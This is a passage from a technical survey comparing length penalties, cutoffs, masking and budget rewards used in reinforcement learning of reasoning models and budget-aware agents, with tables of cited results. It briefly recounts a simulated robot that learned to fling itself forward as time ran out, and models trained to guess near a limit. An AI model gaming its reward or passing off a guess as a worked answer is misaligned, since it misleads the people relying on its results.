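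*Learning When to Stop* (2025), on models that reason in internal vectors instead of text, modifies the Kimi reward. It applies the length penalty only to right answers and centres it on zero, so a group's total reward rises only when more of its answers are right. If the share of right answers falls below a threshold, the penalty's sign flips and longer answers earn more. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes penalties that rise and fall with the model's accuracy, and one that is gentler on long responses. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) minimises length subject to a performance floor, so the length budget shrinks only while the model meets that floor.

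### Charges before and after a model can reason

The stopping condition depends on how much the model currently gains from extra tokens. A model that has not yet learned to reason gains little, which is like having a very large s, so the per-token penalty may train it to stop before it discovers the benefits of longer reasoning.

In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had not yet learned to reason at length, and the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had. They used DAPO's recipe without the ramp and compared several length penalties at several strengths. The limits were 8,000 tokens for the base model and 16,000 for the distilled one, high enough that under 5% of responses hit them at the start of training.

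For the base model, accuracy generally rose with response length, and every increase in the token penalty lowered accuracy. The distilled model did best with a moderate penalty and worse with a stronger one or none. This pattern held when every run got the same 576 GPU-hours instead of the same number of steps, and when the token limit at test time was doubled to 64,000.

Further results, which include programming, show that how accuracy changes with response length also depends on the difficulty of the test. On AIME25, accuracy rose almost steadily with length, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. Even the longest responses in those runs may have been shorter than the best length.

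Nohara and colleagues also studied the distilled model's errors. When responses were too long, the most common answer to a question was still usually right, but the other attempts gave a wider range of answers. When responses were too short, the most common answer was more often wrong. They tried training on only the shortest 8 of 16 responses, but responses still grew longer. They attribute this to the model never learning from its long failures, a weakness that also makes masking risky.

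*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) found a similar split on an artificial task, multiplying a string of plus and minus ones. With the same linear length penalty, reinforcement learning produced a fast and accurate model when it began from a late pretraining checkpoint, but failed when it began from an earlier one. Both studies tested too few models to show how much reasoning ability a model needs before the penalty is added, but they suggest leaving it out until the model can already solve the task at moderate length.

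### A charge as the price of a limit

Developers can fix an average budget of B tokens per response instead of fixing the penalty per token. The standard way to maximise accuracy under that budget is to subtract λ from the reward for each token and adjust λ until the average length equals B. The resulting λ, called the budget's shadow price, is the accuracy that one more token of allowance would add. *CLAUSE* (2025), which trains agents to search knowledge graphs under several budgets, states this as a proposition that holds when returns diminish smoothly. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Dual rule) gives each of an agent's possible budgets its own λ.

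For a single question, a limit per response works the same way. A limit of 5,700 tokens at s = 3,000 has a shadow price of 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, and a charge of that size makes the model stop at the same point. With several questions, the two rules give different results. The next table weights five toy questions equally and sets the limit at 4,178 tokens, so that the average length is the same under both rules. It assumes the model uses the whole limit exactly.

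| Question | Accuracy, limit | Shadow price per 1,000 tokens, limit | Tokens, charge | Accuracy, charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 500 | 100% | 0.000 | 1,800 | 98% |
| s = 3,000 | 75% | 0.083 | 5,700 | 85% |
| s = 6,000 | 50% | 0.083 | 7,200 | 70% |
| s = 12,000 | 29% | 0.059 | 6,100 | 40% |
| s = 20,000 | 19% | 0.041 | 0 | 0% |
| Average | 55% | 0.053 | 4,178 | 58.5% |

The limit has a different shadow price on each question. The charge moves tokens from questions where they add less than 0.05 to accuracy per 1,000 tokens to questions where they add more, which raises average accuracy by almost four points for the same number of tokens. But it leaves the hardest question with no tokens, so whether it is an improvement depends on whether the developers care about average accuracy or the hardest problems.

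In practice, a length limit affects some problems more than others. Liu, Zhou and colleagues found that over 75% of their 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses to AIME questions exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% for MATH500. Training with that limit lowered scores by 4.1 points on AIME24 and 2.1 on MATH500.

*LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to meet an average length budget, B. After each batch, the method raises the penalty weight λ if the average response was longer than B and lowers it otherwise. In the paper's tests, a plain linear penalty made responses extremely short. The method therefore penalizes only tokens beyond B and caps λ so that a short wrong answer cannot outscore a long right one. With B = 2,000 and a limit of 4,000 tokens, the cap is 1. On four mathematics tests, the method reduced DeepScaleR's average response from 5,176 to 2,462 tokens,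 while accuracy fell from 51.1% to 50.3%. Plain GRPO averaged 3,484 tokens and 48.4% accuracy.

The repair turns the penalty into a ramp that starts at B and has a slope that changes during training, but it gives up the exact link between penalty and budget. The paper proves that accuracy falls by at most B/L_max, where L_max is the length limit. With these settings the bound is 50 points, though the paper describes it as conservative. Tokens below B again carry no penalty, so the model can use 2,000 tokens on an easy question that needs 500.

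## Experiments that compare the rules directly

Most results so far come from projects that differ in starting model, data and optimiser as well as in the rule, but a few research groups have tested several rules in the same training pipeline. The broadest comparison is *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, which Lamb and colleagues, mostly at Apple, published in October 2026.

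### Ten rules for agents with a budget

Lamb and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters as agents that must spread one budget across the many turns of a task. In AppWorld, the agent writes Python code to carry out everyday requests with simulated apps. In BabyAI, it moves around a grid and handles objects according to a text instruction. An AppWorld budget limits tokens, calls to the apps, or steps (one step per turn), while a BabyAI budget limits turns. The prompt states the total budget, and after every turn the agent reads how much remains.

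Training used six budgets for each model and resource. In AppWorld, they ranged from the 1st to the 90th percentile of what an agent trained only on task success would use, so such an agent would exceed the tightest budget 99% of the time and the loosest 10% of the time. For the larger model, the budgets ranged from 10 to 29 steps, or from 896 to 3,904 tokens.

Training under every rule used Dr. GRPO with eight attempts per task and budget. In the table, R is 1 for a solved task and 0 otherwise, and c is the attempt's usage divided by its budget. The last two columns give the return for an attempt that exceeds its budget by 20%.

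| Rule | Return | Solved, 20% over | Failed, 20% over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trunc | R, with the attempt stopped at the budget | 0 (stopped unsolved) | 0 |
| Gate | R if c ≤ 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | R if c ≤ 1, otherwise −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Linear-Mag | R − (c − 1)/2 past the budget, deducting at most ½ | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Linear-Cost | R − c/2, deducting at most 1 | 0.40 | −0.60 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | R + 1 − 2σ(2(c − 1)) past the budget | 0.80 | −0.20 |
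| Dual, at its highest price | Linear-Mag's return, minus ½ if c > 1 | 0.40 | −0.60 |

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve. Trunc, Gate and Gate-Neg are the three cutoffs described earlier as cut and score, zero if late, and minus one if late. Gate-Neg follows the reward that Moonshot AI used for its Kimi K3 model, and Linear-Cost follows DeepSeek's capped penalty. Linear-Mag uses DAPO's ramp but starts it at the budget and reaches the maximum at twice the budget, whereas DAPO's ramp ends at the limit.

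Of the remaining three rules, Rate deducts only a learned penalty for exceeding the budget, Exp-Mag exponentially shrinks the reward for a correct response that exceeds the budget, and Sigmoid applies an S-shaped deduction even to responses within the budget.

### How close each rule came to the best

The main measure is the share of tasks an agent solves within its budget. A rule's mean regret is the average gap, in percentage points, between its score and the best rule's score at the same budget. The averages cover eight experiments, with two model sizes and four combinations of environment and resource.

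| Rule | Mean regret | Best rule (% of budgets) | Within 2 points of the best (% of budgets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | 2.92 | 10.8 | 38.8 |
| Gate | 3.33 | 12.4 | 39.8 |
| Linear-Cost | 3.75 | 11.6 | 39.3 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 3.82 | 20.1 | 36.9 |
| Sigmoid | 4.31 | 14.0 | 39.2 |
| Exp-Mag | 4.32 | 7.8 | 22.9 |
| Gate-Neg | 6.00 | 16.1 | 26.0 |
| Rate | 7.46 | 3.1 | 26.0 |
| Trunc | 7.56 | 6.6 | 20.5 |
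| Linear-Mag | 14.01 | 3.1 | 6.5 |

The ranking of the top few rules is not reliable. Most comparisons used a single random seed, and when Lamb and colleagues trained Linear-Mag with three seeds in one setting, its scores at intermediate budgets varied by about ten points between seeds. Sigmoid-Gate's scores varied by only a few points across three seeds and were generally higher than Linear-Mag's at tight and intermediate budgets. The evidence that Linear-Mag ranks last is therefore stronger than the evidence that Dual ranks first.

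Gate and Trunc both give no reward to an attempt that fails to solve the task within the budget, yet Gate's regret is less than half of Trunc's. Lamb and colleagues attribute the difference to training on actions past the budget. Under Gate, the attempt continues after the budget runs out, and if another attempt in the group succeeded, the update makes all of the late attempt's actions less likely, including those past the budget. Trunc stops the attempt at the budget, so the agent gets no training on later actions.

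This explains why an agent would overrun less when nothing stops it. It is less clear why the agent would solve more tasks in time, because it only takes the discouraged actions after the attempt has failed. The effect would have to spread to earlier decisions, which is possible because the same network makes all the decisions. The comparison also gave every rule the same number of updates, although Trunc took less computing time to train.

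Gate did well despite the earlier worry that giving zero reward for finishing late makes a model less likely to stop. This is probably because these agents, unlike models that cannot see their limit, can read when they are over budget, so training can discourage finishing late without discouraging finishing on time.

Gate-Neg generally had the highest natural compliance, the share of attempts that end within budget when nothing stops them from running over, but it produced fewer successes. As in the earlier guessing example, a reward of −1 for running over can make giving up worth more than continuing, and Lamb and colleagues suspect that this penalty makes agents hesitate near the budget. Gate-Neg was still the best rule at 16% of budgets, the second-highest share after Sigmoid-Gate, so it must have done badly at some others.

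When agents did overrun under Gate or Gate-Neg, they generally overran by little, although neither penalty grows with the size of the overrun.

### Why the ramp came last

Under Linear-Mag, a late success keeps most of its reward. Suppose an agent solves a task 80% of the time when it uses 20% more than the budget, and 60% of the time when it stays within the budget. Overrunning earns 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 on average and staying within the budget earns 0.60, so Linear-Mag trains the agent to overrun, even though the evaluation counts every late success as a failure.

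The gentle slope cannot be the whole explanation, because Linear-Cost has the same slope past the budget and a regret of only 3.75. But Linear-Cost also deducts for every step inside the budget, so solutions that use less of the budget always score higher and the agent tends to finish under budget. Under Linear-Mag, the agent has almost no reason to leave a margin, since a small overrun barely lowers the reward. Sigmoid-Gate has no deduction inside the budget either, but its slope just past the budget is twice as steep, which seems to have been enough to discourage overruns.

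This experiment is a weak test of DAPO's original ramp, because DAPO's deduction reaches its full size at the length where generation is cut off, so a response cannot exceed that limit and keep most of its reward. The experiment does show what happens when developers treat the start of the ramp as the intended limit.

Dual improves on the ramp by adding a flat penalty for any overrun. Training keeps a separate flat penalty for each budget and raises it while more than 5% of attempts exceed that budget. The flat penalty is capped at ½ so that a late success never scores below an on-time failure. The ramp is still useful when every attempt in a group fails and overruns, because the flat penalty is then the same for all of them and cancels out, while the ramp ranks them by how far they went over. Such groups can be common at tight budgets early in training. Regret is 14.01 with the ramp alone,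 7.46 with the flat penalty alone (Rate), and 2.92 with both.

### Budgets and tasks the agents had not seen

Telling a model its budget has little effect if nothing in training depends on that budget. The untrained 9-billion and 4-billion-parameter models solved 37% and 19% of AppWorld tasks within a budget of 36 steps, although they read the same budget messages. An agent trained only on task success did better but still complied weakly with the budget.

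Agents trained with the stronger rules used more resources on hard tasks and, under step and token budgets, generally used more when the budget was larger. Agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual made about 1.9 app calls per step with a 10-step budget and 1.5 to 1.6 with a 32-step budget. The agent trained only on task success made about one call per step whatever its budget. The prompt advised every agent to combine calls, so the difference came from the budget rewards, which taught agents to follow the advice.

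These agents also did well at AppWorld budgets outside the training set. The step and app-call tests included budgets above and below the training range, but the token tests used only budgets between the training values. Lamb and colleagues then tested the step-budget agents, without retraining, on 417 harder AppWorld tasks, some with unfamiliar apps, and on 3,116 scenarios from ASTRA, a personal-assistant benchmark. On both, agents trained with the stronger rules generally still did better than the untrained model and the agent trained on task success. Gate-Neg was again among the most compliant. The ASTRA tests kept AppWorld's Python interface and most of its instructions, so the results are evidence of transfer to new tasks and tools, but not to a new way of acting.

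The study covers one model family in simulated environments, and each trained agent handles a single resource. Training had also not finished, since scores rose at many budgets when the seed study continued from 120 to 200 updates. No rule produced perfect compliance, and Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget still needs an external cutoff.

### Masking and the ramp inside DAPO

He, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *VL Norm*, compared masking and the ramp as alternatives within an otherwise identical recipe, which DAPO's own ablation did not do. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on CountDown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The three runs used DAPO with masking, with the ramp, and with neither.

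Masking produced the longest responses and the ramp the shortest, and neither improved accuracy. He, Luo and colleagues think that masking lengthened responses because overlong ones were no longer penalized, and that the ramp limited exploration. The ramp was much tighter than DAPO's. Its buffer covered the last 2,048 tokens before a limit of 3,072, so deductions began at 1,024 tokens, a third of the way to the limit. Rewards were also 0 and 1, which made a deduction of DAPO's size twice as large relative to the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers.

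A change to the optimiser did more than either rule. *VL Norm* weights each response by the inverse of its length, because the noise in a response's contribution to the update grows roughly in proportion to its length. It then rescales the weights to a constant total. Replacing DAPO's usual averaging with VL Norm raised accuracy from 86.6% to 91.3% after 1,000 steps. The relative weights within a group are the same as in plain GRPO, so the drift towards short successes and long failures could remain.

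The effect of masking on length may depend on the limit. *Part I* tested masking on 8-billion-parameter models. With a limit of 20,000 tokens, masking made responses longer and brought little benefit. With a limit of 8,000, it clearly helped and made responses shorter. In models that already had instruction training, masking also reduced the share of overlong responses that were stuck repeating themselves. This fits Nvidia's results on masking but not Skywork's.

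### A bonus instead of a cutoff

Liu, Zhou and colleagues compared cutoffs with other length rewards by writing them all in one form:

reward = C + λ · S

C is the reward for correctness, S is a reward for length, and λ determines which responses S applies to. A plain cutoff sets C = 0 and λ = 1, with S equal to the correctness reward up to the limit and 0 beyond it. *ThinkPrune* does the same but tightens the limit in stages. Kimi k1.5 keeps the correctness reward as C and adds its group-relative length term to every response.

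The cutoff's weakness is that it has no separate reward for correctness, so a right answer past the limit gets nothing. LASER uses a correctness reward, C, of 1 for a right answer and −0.5 for a wrong one, and adds a bonus of 0.5 if a right answer is no longer than a target. A right answer within the target therefore gets 1.5, and a longer one still gets 1. The length limit is 16,384 tokens, so truncation is rare.

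In the group of eight, with a target of 8,000 tokens, A, C and D get an advantage of +0.98, F and G get +0.42, and B, E and H get −1.26. F and G therefore become more likely, whereas a cutoff at 8,000 would make them less likely. In a group where every answer is right, the bonus still favours the shorter ones, but only until they all fit the target.

The table shows results for a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over four mathematics tests. L1-Max gives the model a token budget for each question and reduces the reward for correct answers that exceed it.

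| Rule | Average accuracy (%) | AIME24 accuracy (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.9 | 28.9 | 10,177 |
| Cutoff at 10,240 | 56.7 | 26.9 | 3,489 |
| Cutoff at 8,192 | 55.3 | 24.8 | 2,915 |
| Cutoff at 4,096 | 49.4 | 19.2 | 1,646 |
| L1-Max, budgets up to 4,096 | 51.4 | 20.0 | 1,245 |
| LASER, target 2,048 | 57.1 | 29.2 | 2,895 |
| LASER, target 8,192 | 60.2 | 31.5 | 4,509 |
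| LASER-D, targets from 4,096 | 60.3 | 34.2 | 3,520 |

The fairest comparisons are between rows with similar average response lengths. Responses average about 2,900 tokens with both the 8,192-token cutoff and LASER with a target of 2,048, but LASER is 1.8 points more accurate overall and 4.4 points more accurate on AIME24. The cutoff stopped over 45% of responses at the start of training and still stopped more than 10% after 200 steps.

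LASER-D sets separate target lengths for easy, medium and hard questions, based on how many responses in a group are right. About every 20 steps, it picks the shortest target at which at least one response is likely to be complete and correct. During training, the target for medium questions fell from over 10,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000, while the target for hard questions stayed near the length limit. With the 7-billion-parameter version, LASER-D scored 75.4% using 3,315 tokens, while the cutoff at 8,192 scored 72.2% using 3,598.

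The experiment does not include a run that uses the long limit without a length reward, so it is unclear how much of LASER's gain over the starting model comes from ordinary reinforcement learning.

### How much the optimiser explains

The *DLER* experiments support the opposite conclusion. Liu, Dong and colleagues used their improved recipe to train the distilled 7-billion-parameter model with each of four penalties at a target of 4,000 tokens: the plain cutoff, L1-Max, LASER's bonus and a penalty that follows a cosine curve around the target. LASER's bonus did better here than in the models its inventors had released. But none of the penalties produced outputs that were both shorter and more accurate than the others did. Each gave a different trade-off between length and accuracy along the same curve, and the plain cutoff was competitive with the rest.

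The two studies are similar enough to show how much the rest of the training setup matters. Both trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 40,000 competition questions, with almost the same length limit. With a cutoff at 4,096 tokens, Liu, Zhou and colleagues saw AIME24 accuracy fall from 28.9% to 19.2%. With a cutoff at 4,000, Liu, Dong and colleagues saw it rise from 29.8% to 34.4%, which left the final scores about 15 points apart. The runs also differed in batch size and in the number of responses per question.

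Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to the noise that tight cutoffs add to GRPO's advantages. Before any training, the variance of the advantages was 0.29 with a limit of 16,000 tokens and 0.40 with a limit of 4,000. A gentler reward such as LASER's avoids some of this noise, so it helps most when the optimiser handles noise badly. If that is right, the plain cutoff has a practical benefit, because only it ends every response at the target, which makes training faster. Zhao, Chen and colleagues chose a plain length threshold for their imitation method because of this finding.

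The experiments by Nohara and colleagues also suggest that the form of the penalty matters less than the length it produces. The distilled model was most accurate at a moderate length under each of three penalties, which differ in how they treat correct answers. On AIME24, a 4-billion-parameter base model scored 24.7% at about 6,600 tokens with one of these penalties, compared with 19.5% at over 12,000 tokens without a penalty.

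A flat penalty may be an exception. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares several ways of penalising reasoning steps in a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. A flat penalty on every step severely reduced accuracy on AIME, whereas spreading a set total penalty evenly over the steps did not. The paper's own method, which weights the steps unequally, matched the even split at 53.4% average accuracy and used 3,486 tokens instead of 4,676. The toy model also predicts that a flat penalty will reduce accuracy on hard questions.

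The comparisons also differ in the starting model, how often responses exceed the limit, and whether the model can see that limit. Agents in the study by Lamb and colleagues see their budget every turn, while the prompts for the plain cutoffs and LASER do not include one.

| Rule | Study | Conditions | Effect on length | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff that stops generation | Liu, Zhou and colleagues | Distilled 1.5B, limit 8,192, over 45% truncated at first | 10,177 → 2,915 tokens | 56.9% → 55.3% |
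| Cutoff that stops generation | Liu, Dong and colleagues | Distilled 7B, limit 4,000, no response rewarded on nearly half of questions at first | 7,747 → 2,405 tokens | 68.0% → 69.7% |
| Zero if late | Lamb and colleagues | Trained 4B and 9B agents, budget shown every turn | Small overruns | 4.2 points less regret than stopping at the budget |
| Minus one if late | Lamb and colleagues | Same agents | Highest natural compliance | 2.7 points more regret than zero if late |
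| Masking | He, Luo and colleagues | 3B on number puzzles, limit 3,072, frequent overruns | Longest responses | No gain |
| Masking | *Part I* | 8B on mathematics | Shorter at a limit of 8,000, longer at 20,000 | Clear gain at 8,000, little at 20,000 |
| Ramp up to the limit | He, Luo and colleagues | Same puzzles, deductions from 1,024 tokens | Shortest responses | No gain |
| Ramp starting at the budget | Lamb and colleagues | Same agents | No direct pressure inside the budget | Highest regret, 14.0 points |
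| Capped charge | Lamb and colleagues | Same agents | Pressure from the first action | Regret of 3.8 points |
| Fixed charge per reasoning step | *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* | Distilled 1.5B | Shorter than with no penalty | Severe loss on AIME |
| Bonus for short right answers | Liu, Zhou and colleagues | Distilled 1.5B, target 8,192, limit 16,384 | 10,177 → 4,509 tokens | 56.9% → 60.2% |

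## Whether a model learns to finish early or to race the limit

Average length and accuracy do not show how a model behaves as it gets close to a limit. A length limit could teach any of four behaviours:

1. Shorter reasoning throughout: the model writes less on every question, even when it is nowhere near the limit.
2. Last-moment finishing: the model reasons until it has just enough tokens left to state an answer.
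3. Guessing: the model reasons as it would without a limit and, when few tokens remain, gives the likeliest answer so far.
4. Running over: the model keeps reasoning until the limit stops it.

The distribution of response lengths helps distinguish these behaviors. If a model trained at T = 8,000 has learned shorter reasoning, most of its responses stay short when a test allows 32,000 tokens. If it finishes at the last moment, its response lengths peak just below 8,000, and the peak should move if the limit does. If it guesses, the same peak appears, but many of the answers there are wrong on questions the model gets right with more room. If it runs over, its truncation rate is high. By this test, Skywork's Stage I model had mostly learned shorter reasoning, since its responses stayed short with 32,000 tokens available.

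### Whether the model can see the limit

The reward under a cutoff is flat up to the limit, so a model that knows exactly how many tokens remain has no reason to stop while more reasoning could still help. A model needs a safety margin only if it does not know this. In the toy model with s = 3,000 and T = 8,000, reducing the spread from 1,000 tokens to 100 raises the best length to aim for from 6,000 tokens to about 7,700. Training with a cutoff should therefore teach a model to finish early if it cannot see the limit and just before the limit if it can.

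Older work on reinforcement learning supports this argument. Simulated robots and game agents usually act for a fixed number of steps before the simulator resets, and they often cannot tell from their observations how many steps remain. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) compared agents that observe the time left with agents that do not.

In the simplest example, an agent can stay where it is and get no reward, or jump and get a reward of 1. The jump leads into a trap that gives a reward of -1 for every further step, so the best plan is to jump on the last step. An agent that knows how many steps remain can learn to do this. In a ten-step episode, an agent that doesn't know does best by never jumping, because every moment before the jump looks the same to it.

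Another example shows why risk becomes worthwhile late. A car stuck in a queue earns a reward of 1 if it reaches an exit before time runs out. Waiting moves it forward one slot 50% of the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time, causes a crash 10% of the time, and otherwise leaves it in place. If the car is one slot from the exit with two steps left, it should wait first and overtake only if waiting fails. This succeeds 90% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), compared with 88% for overtaking at once (0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8). With one step left, overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and waiting only 50%. Agents that could see the remaining time learned to adjust their risk in this way. Agents without this information settled on fixed mixtures of waiting and overtaking, which differed between training runs.

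An agent that can observe its remaining time can also learn behaviour that is useless beyond the limit. A simulated one-legged robot learned to throw itself forward and fall just as its time ran out, because the fall gained distance and the simulation ended before falling could reduce its reward.

A reasoning model is somewhere between these two kinds of agent. Pardo and colleagues point out that if the limit never varies, an agent can work out the time left by counting its own steps. A model could in principle do the same, since its whole response is in its input, but the evidence suggests that models count poorly. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) asked six models to estimate how many tokens a response had taken. The estimates were 19% too low for ordinary responses and 24% too high for responses that complained of too little space. An error of a fifth on a limit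 of 8,000 is 1,600 tokens. With that spread, the toy model's best aim is about 5,400 tokens, which matches Skywork's average. The exact match is luck, since the difficulty s = 3,000 was an arbitrary choice, but the calculation shows that ordinary miscounting is enough to explain a large margin.

A model that finishes early has not necessarily learned to leave a margin before the limit. GRPO averages the loss over each answer's length, which also shortens correct answers, with or without a limit.

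### Limits that exist only in training

Pardo and colleagues distinguish limits that are part of the task from limits that only make training convenient. An 8,000-token training limit is the second kind if users will allow 32,000 tokens. If training treats the cutoff as the real end of the task, the model learns to give no value to anything that would come after it.

When an episode is interrupted, the proposed remedy, partial-episode bootstrapping, adds the agent's estimate of the reward it would still have earned. With this change, the one-legged robot learned from episodes of only 200 steps to keep hopping for at least a million.

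For F, G and H, the equivalent would be a reward equal to the estimated chance that each response would have ended in a right answer. Mask-before is a crude version of this. It gives a truncated response an advantage of zero, as if its estimated chance were 60%, the accuracy of the finished responses in the group of eight. That is far too high for a response stuck in a loop, and probably too high for most hard questions, which helps explain why mask-before lets models run over the limit.

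### One decision near the limit

Suppose a model knows its response has reached token 7,800 of 8,000. If it guesses now, it has a 30% chance of being right. If it keeps reasoning, it has a 25% chance of finishing in time, and a finished answer would be right 80% of the time, so its chance of giving a right answer in time is 20%.

The table gives the expected score for each choice on the 0/1 scale. The ramp, which is DAPO's penalty adjusted to this scale, starts at 6,000 tokens and reaches a deduction of 0.5 at the limit. The per-token penalty is 0.05 per 1,000 tokens. Under masking, a finished response scores its reward minus the average for its group of eight (0.375 or 0.6), and a truncated one scores zero.

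| Rule | Guess now | Keep reasoning | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-reward cutoff | 0.30 | 0.20 | Guess |
| Minus one if late | 0.30 | −0.55 | Guess |
| Ramp | −0.15 | −0.29 | Guess |
| Per-token charge | −0.09 | −0.20 | Guess |
| Mask-after | −0.08 | +0.11 | Keep reasoning |
| Mask-before | −0.30 | +0.05 | Keep reasoning |

Under the plain cutoff, guessing has an expected reward 0.10 higher than continuing, which is the difference between their chances of being right. If late responses get −1, even a guess with no chance of being right beats continuing. The ramp widens the gap from 0.10 to 0.14 because a truncated response incurs the full deduction.

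The token penalty barely affects this decision. The penalty for the 7,800 tokens already written is the same either way, and 200 more tokens add only 0.01. The penalty has its effect much earlier, since a model trained with it would have stopped at about 5,700 tokens on a question with s = 3,000 and would rarely get into this position.

Masking instead favours continuing, because a guess would need a 48% chance of being right to beat it under mask-after, and 65% under mask-before. The ramp would also favour running past the limit if it started there and a late answer kept most of its reward, as in the worst-performing rule in the Apple comparison.

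If the user will also stop the model at 8,000 tokens, guessing is the right decision. But a correct guess earns as much as a worked-out answer, and a response that reports running out of tokens earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. None of the rules therefore rewards the model for saying that its answer is a guess.

A model without information about how many tokens remain cannot reliably choose between guessing now and continuing to reason. At token 7,800, it might have 200 tokens left or, given what it has to go on, 2,000, and with 2,000 left, continuing could easily be better. Training can still make the model finish sooner on average, but it cannot teach it to guess at the right moment.

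### Where trained models actually stop

Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Cache*, argue that training under a length limit teaches models to stop too early when a test allows far more tokens, because only responses that end within the training limit earn a reward. They found that 99% of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's responses on recent competition mathematics ended within 16,000 tokens, although the model's context window (the most text it can handle at once) is 262,144 tokens.

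The measurement cannot confirm that the model's training limit caused these lengths, because the limit is not public and Wu and colleagues inferred that it was about 16,000 from the same lengths.

If the limit was 16,000 tokens, the model usually finished well before reaching it. About half of the responses ended within 4,000 tokens and about 80% within 8,000. Many of these responses continued from a summary of an earlier attempt, which may have shortened them.

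Wu and colleagues also show that the model ended its responses well before further reasoning stopped being useful. In their method, the model writes a response, summarises it, discards the response and starts again from the summary. With twelve rounds of up to 16,000 tokens each and no further training, accuracy on the same competition rose from 39.8% to 56.7%. Training the model to reason from summaries raised it to 66.3%. Restarting from a summary may itself have contributed to these gains.

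Models do not always stay within their training limit when a test allows longer responses. The *ThinkPrune* models often wrote past their last training limit, and DeepCoder was more accurate when allowed twice as many tokens as in training.

Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026), in *The Halt Vector*, found that rewards based on the final answer and response length can fail to shorten the typical response. They trained a 7-billion-parameter distilled model with GRPO, using either a simple length penalty or a budget set separately for each problem. On a set of competition questions, average thinking length fell by 0.3% to 5.9%, with the largest reduction under the simple penalty. Under that penalty, however, the median response grew from 4,100 to 4,414 tokens. The reduction came from a small group of very long responses, especially ones in which the model had reached the right answer and then reasoned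 its way to a wrong one.

Their explanation is that one score for a response of about 5,000 tokens gives the model very little information about where it should have stopped. On their development questions, stopping at the best moment would have raised accuracy from 66% to 82%, because continued reasoning turned a right answer into a wrong one on 21% of problems and corrected a wrong one on only 5%. The toy curve leaves out this effect because it never falls. On such questions even a plain cutoff rewards stopping earlier, but the model still did not learn to do so.

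But this result does not hold for outcome rewards in general. The *DLER* recipe cut the same model's average response by more than two thirds, a reduction too large to come only from shortening the longest responses. Jayabahu and Adeleke accept that a well-tuned length penalty is at least as efficient as their method. Their failed runs probably reflect particular rewards and training settings more than the limits of reinforcement learning.

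In another experiment in the same paper, the model seems to have learned one stopping length for every question. Jayabahu and Adeleke cut the model's own correct responses at the point where it could already answer, then trained the model to imitate them, with extra weight on the last 128 or so tokens. With a weight of 2, responses became 13% shorter and accuracy fell by 4 points. With a weight of 10, they became 49% shorter and accuracy fell by 24 points, mostly on the hardest problems. This was imitation training with no length limit, so it shows only that a model can learn to stop at roughly the same length regardless of the question. A tight cutoff might have the same effect, with a similar loss of accuracy on hard questions.

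The successful method found a direction in the model's internal activity that controls how long it thinks, then trained the model to move along that direction once it could answer. After training on 24 problems, thinking length fell by 20% to 24% on five test sets, with accuracy within about two points of the original. The reduction was larger on problems where the model had more unnecessary reasoning to remove (a correlation of 0.70). Better stopping also reduced the share of responses that ran to the 16,000-token cap on AIME questions, from between 31% and 38% to between 6% and 9%.

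### Stopping once the answer has settled

In *Settle*, Brown, Fu and Russell (2026) train the stopping decision directly. They take a finished response, interrupt copies of it at up to 40 points and ask for an answer at each. A point is stable if its answer agrees with every later answer, including the last. They then train the model to stop reasoning at stable points and continue at unstable ones, while a penalty keeps the rest of its predictions close to the original model's.

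The method shows that in about 88% of the original 4-billion-parameter model's responses to a standard set of mathematics problems, a right answer appeared early and never changed. In those responses, the model reached that answer after a median of 21% of the tokens. A cutoff does little to remove the tokens that follow.

They also compared this with simply lowering the cap on the original model and asking any response that hit the cap for an immediate answer, which amounts to forced guessing:

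| Method | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, cap of 16,384 | 95.2 | 4,829 |
| Cap of 4,096, then a forced answer | 87.7 | 3,115 |
| Cap of 2,560, then a forced answer | 80.8 | 2,314 |
| *Settle*, light setting | 94.7 | 2,904 |
| *Settle*, stronger setting | 93.7 | 2,356 |

At about 2,300 tokens, stopping when the answer settles is 13 points more accurate than guessing when a cap is reached. The caps applied only at test time, so the table does not show how the same model would behave after training with a 4,096-token limit. It does show that a model can learn to recognize which questions it has finished, and that a uniform limit is a poor substitute for that ability.

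The labels require only agreement between the model's own attempts, not correct answers. A model that is consistently wrong therefore also learns to stop early. This saves tokens but removes the small chance that the model would have corrected itself by continuing past the end of the recorded response.

### Models that see their budget

The controller in *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* observes the remaining budget at every step, so it can act on it. Its reward is meant to keep it from quitting questions it has not solved. A right answer within the budget earns 1, and the reward falls as the overrun grows. A wrong answer loses an amount proportional to the distance from the budget in either direction:

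reward for a wrong answer = −α·|b|

Here b is the share of the budget left at the end, which is negative after an overrun, and α sets the size of the penalty. With α = 0.5, a wrong answer that leaves 80% of the budget unused scores −0.4, and one that uses the budget exactly scores 0. (In practice a margin of 10% around the budget carries no penalty.)

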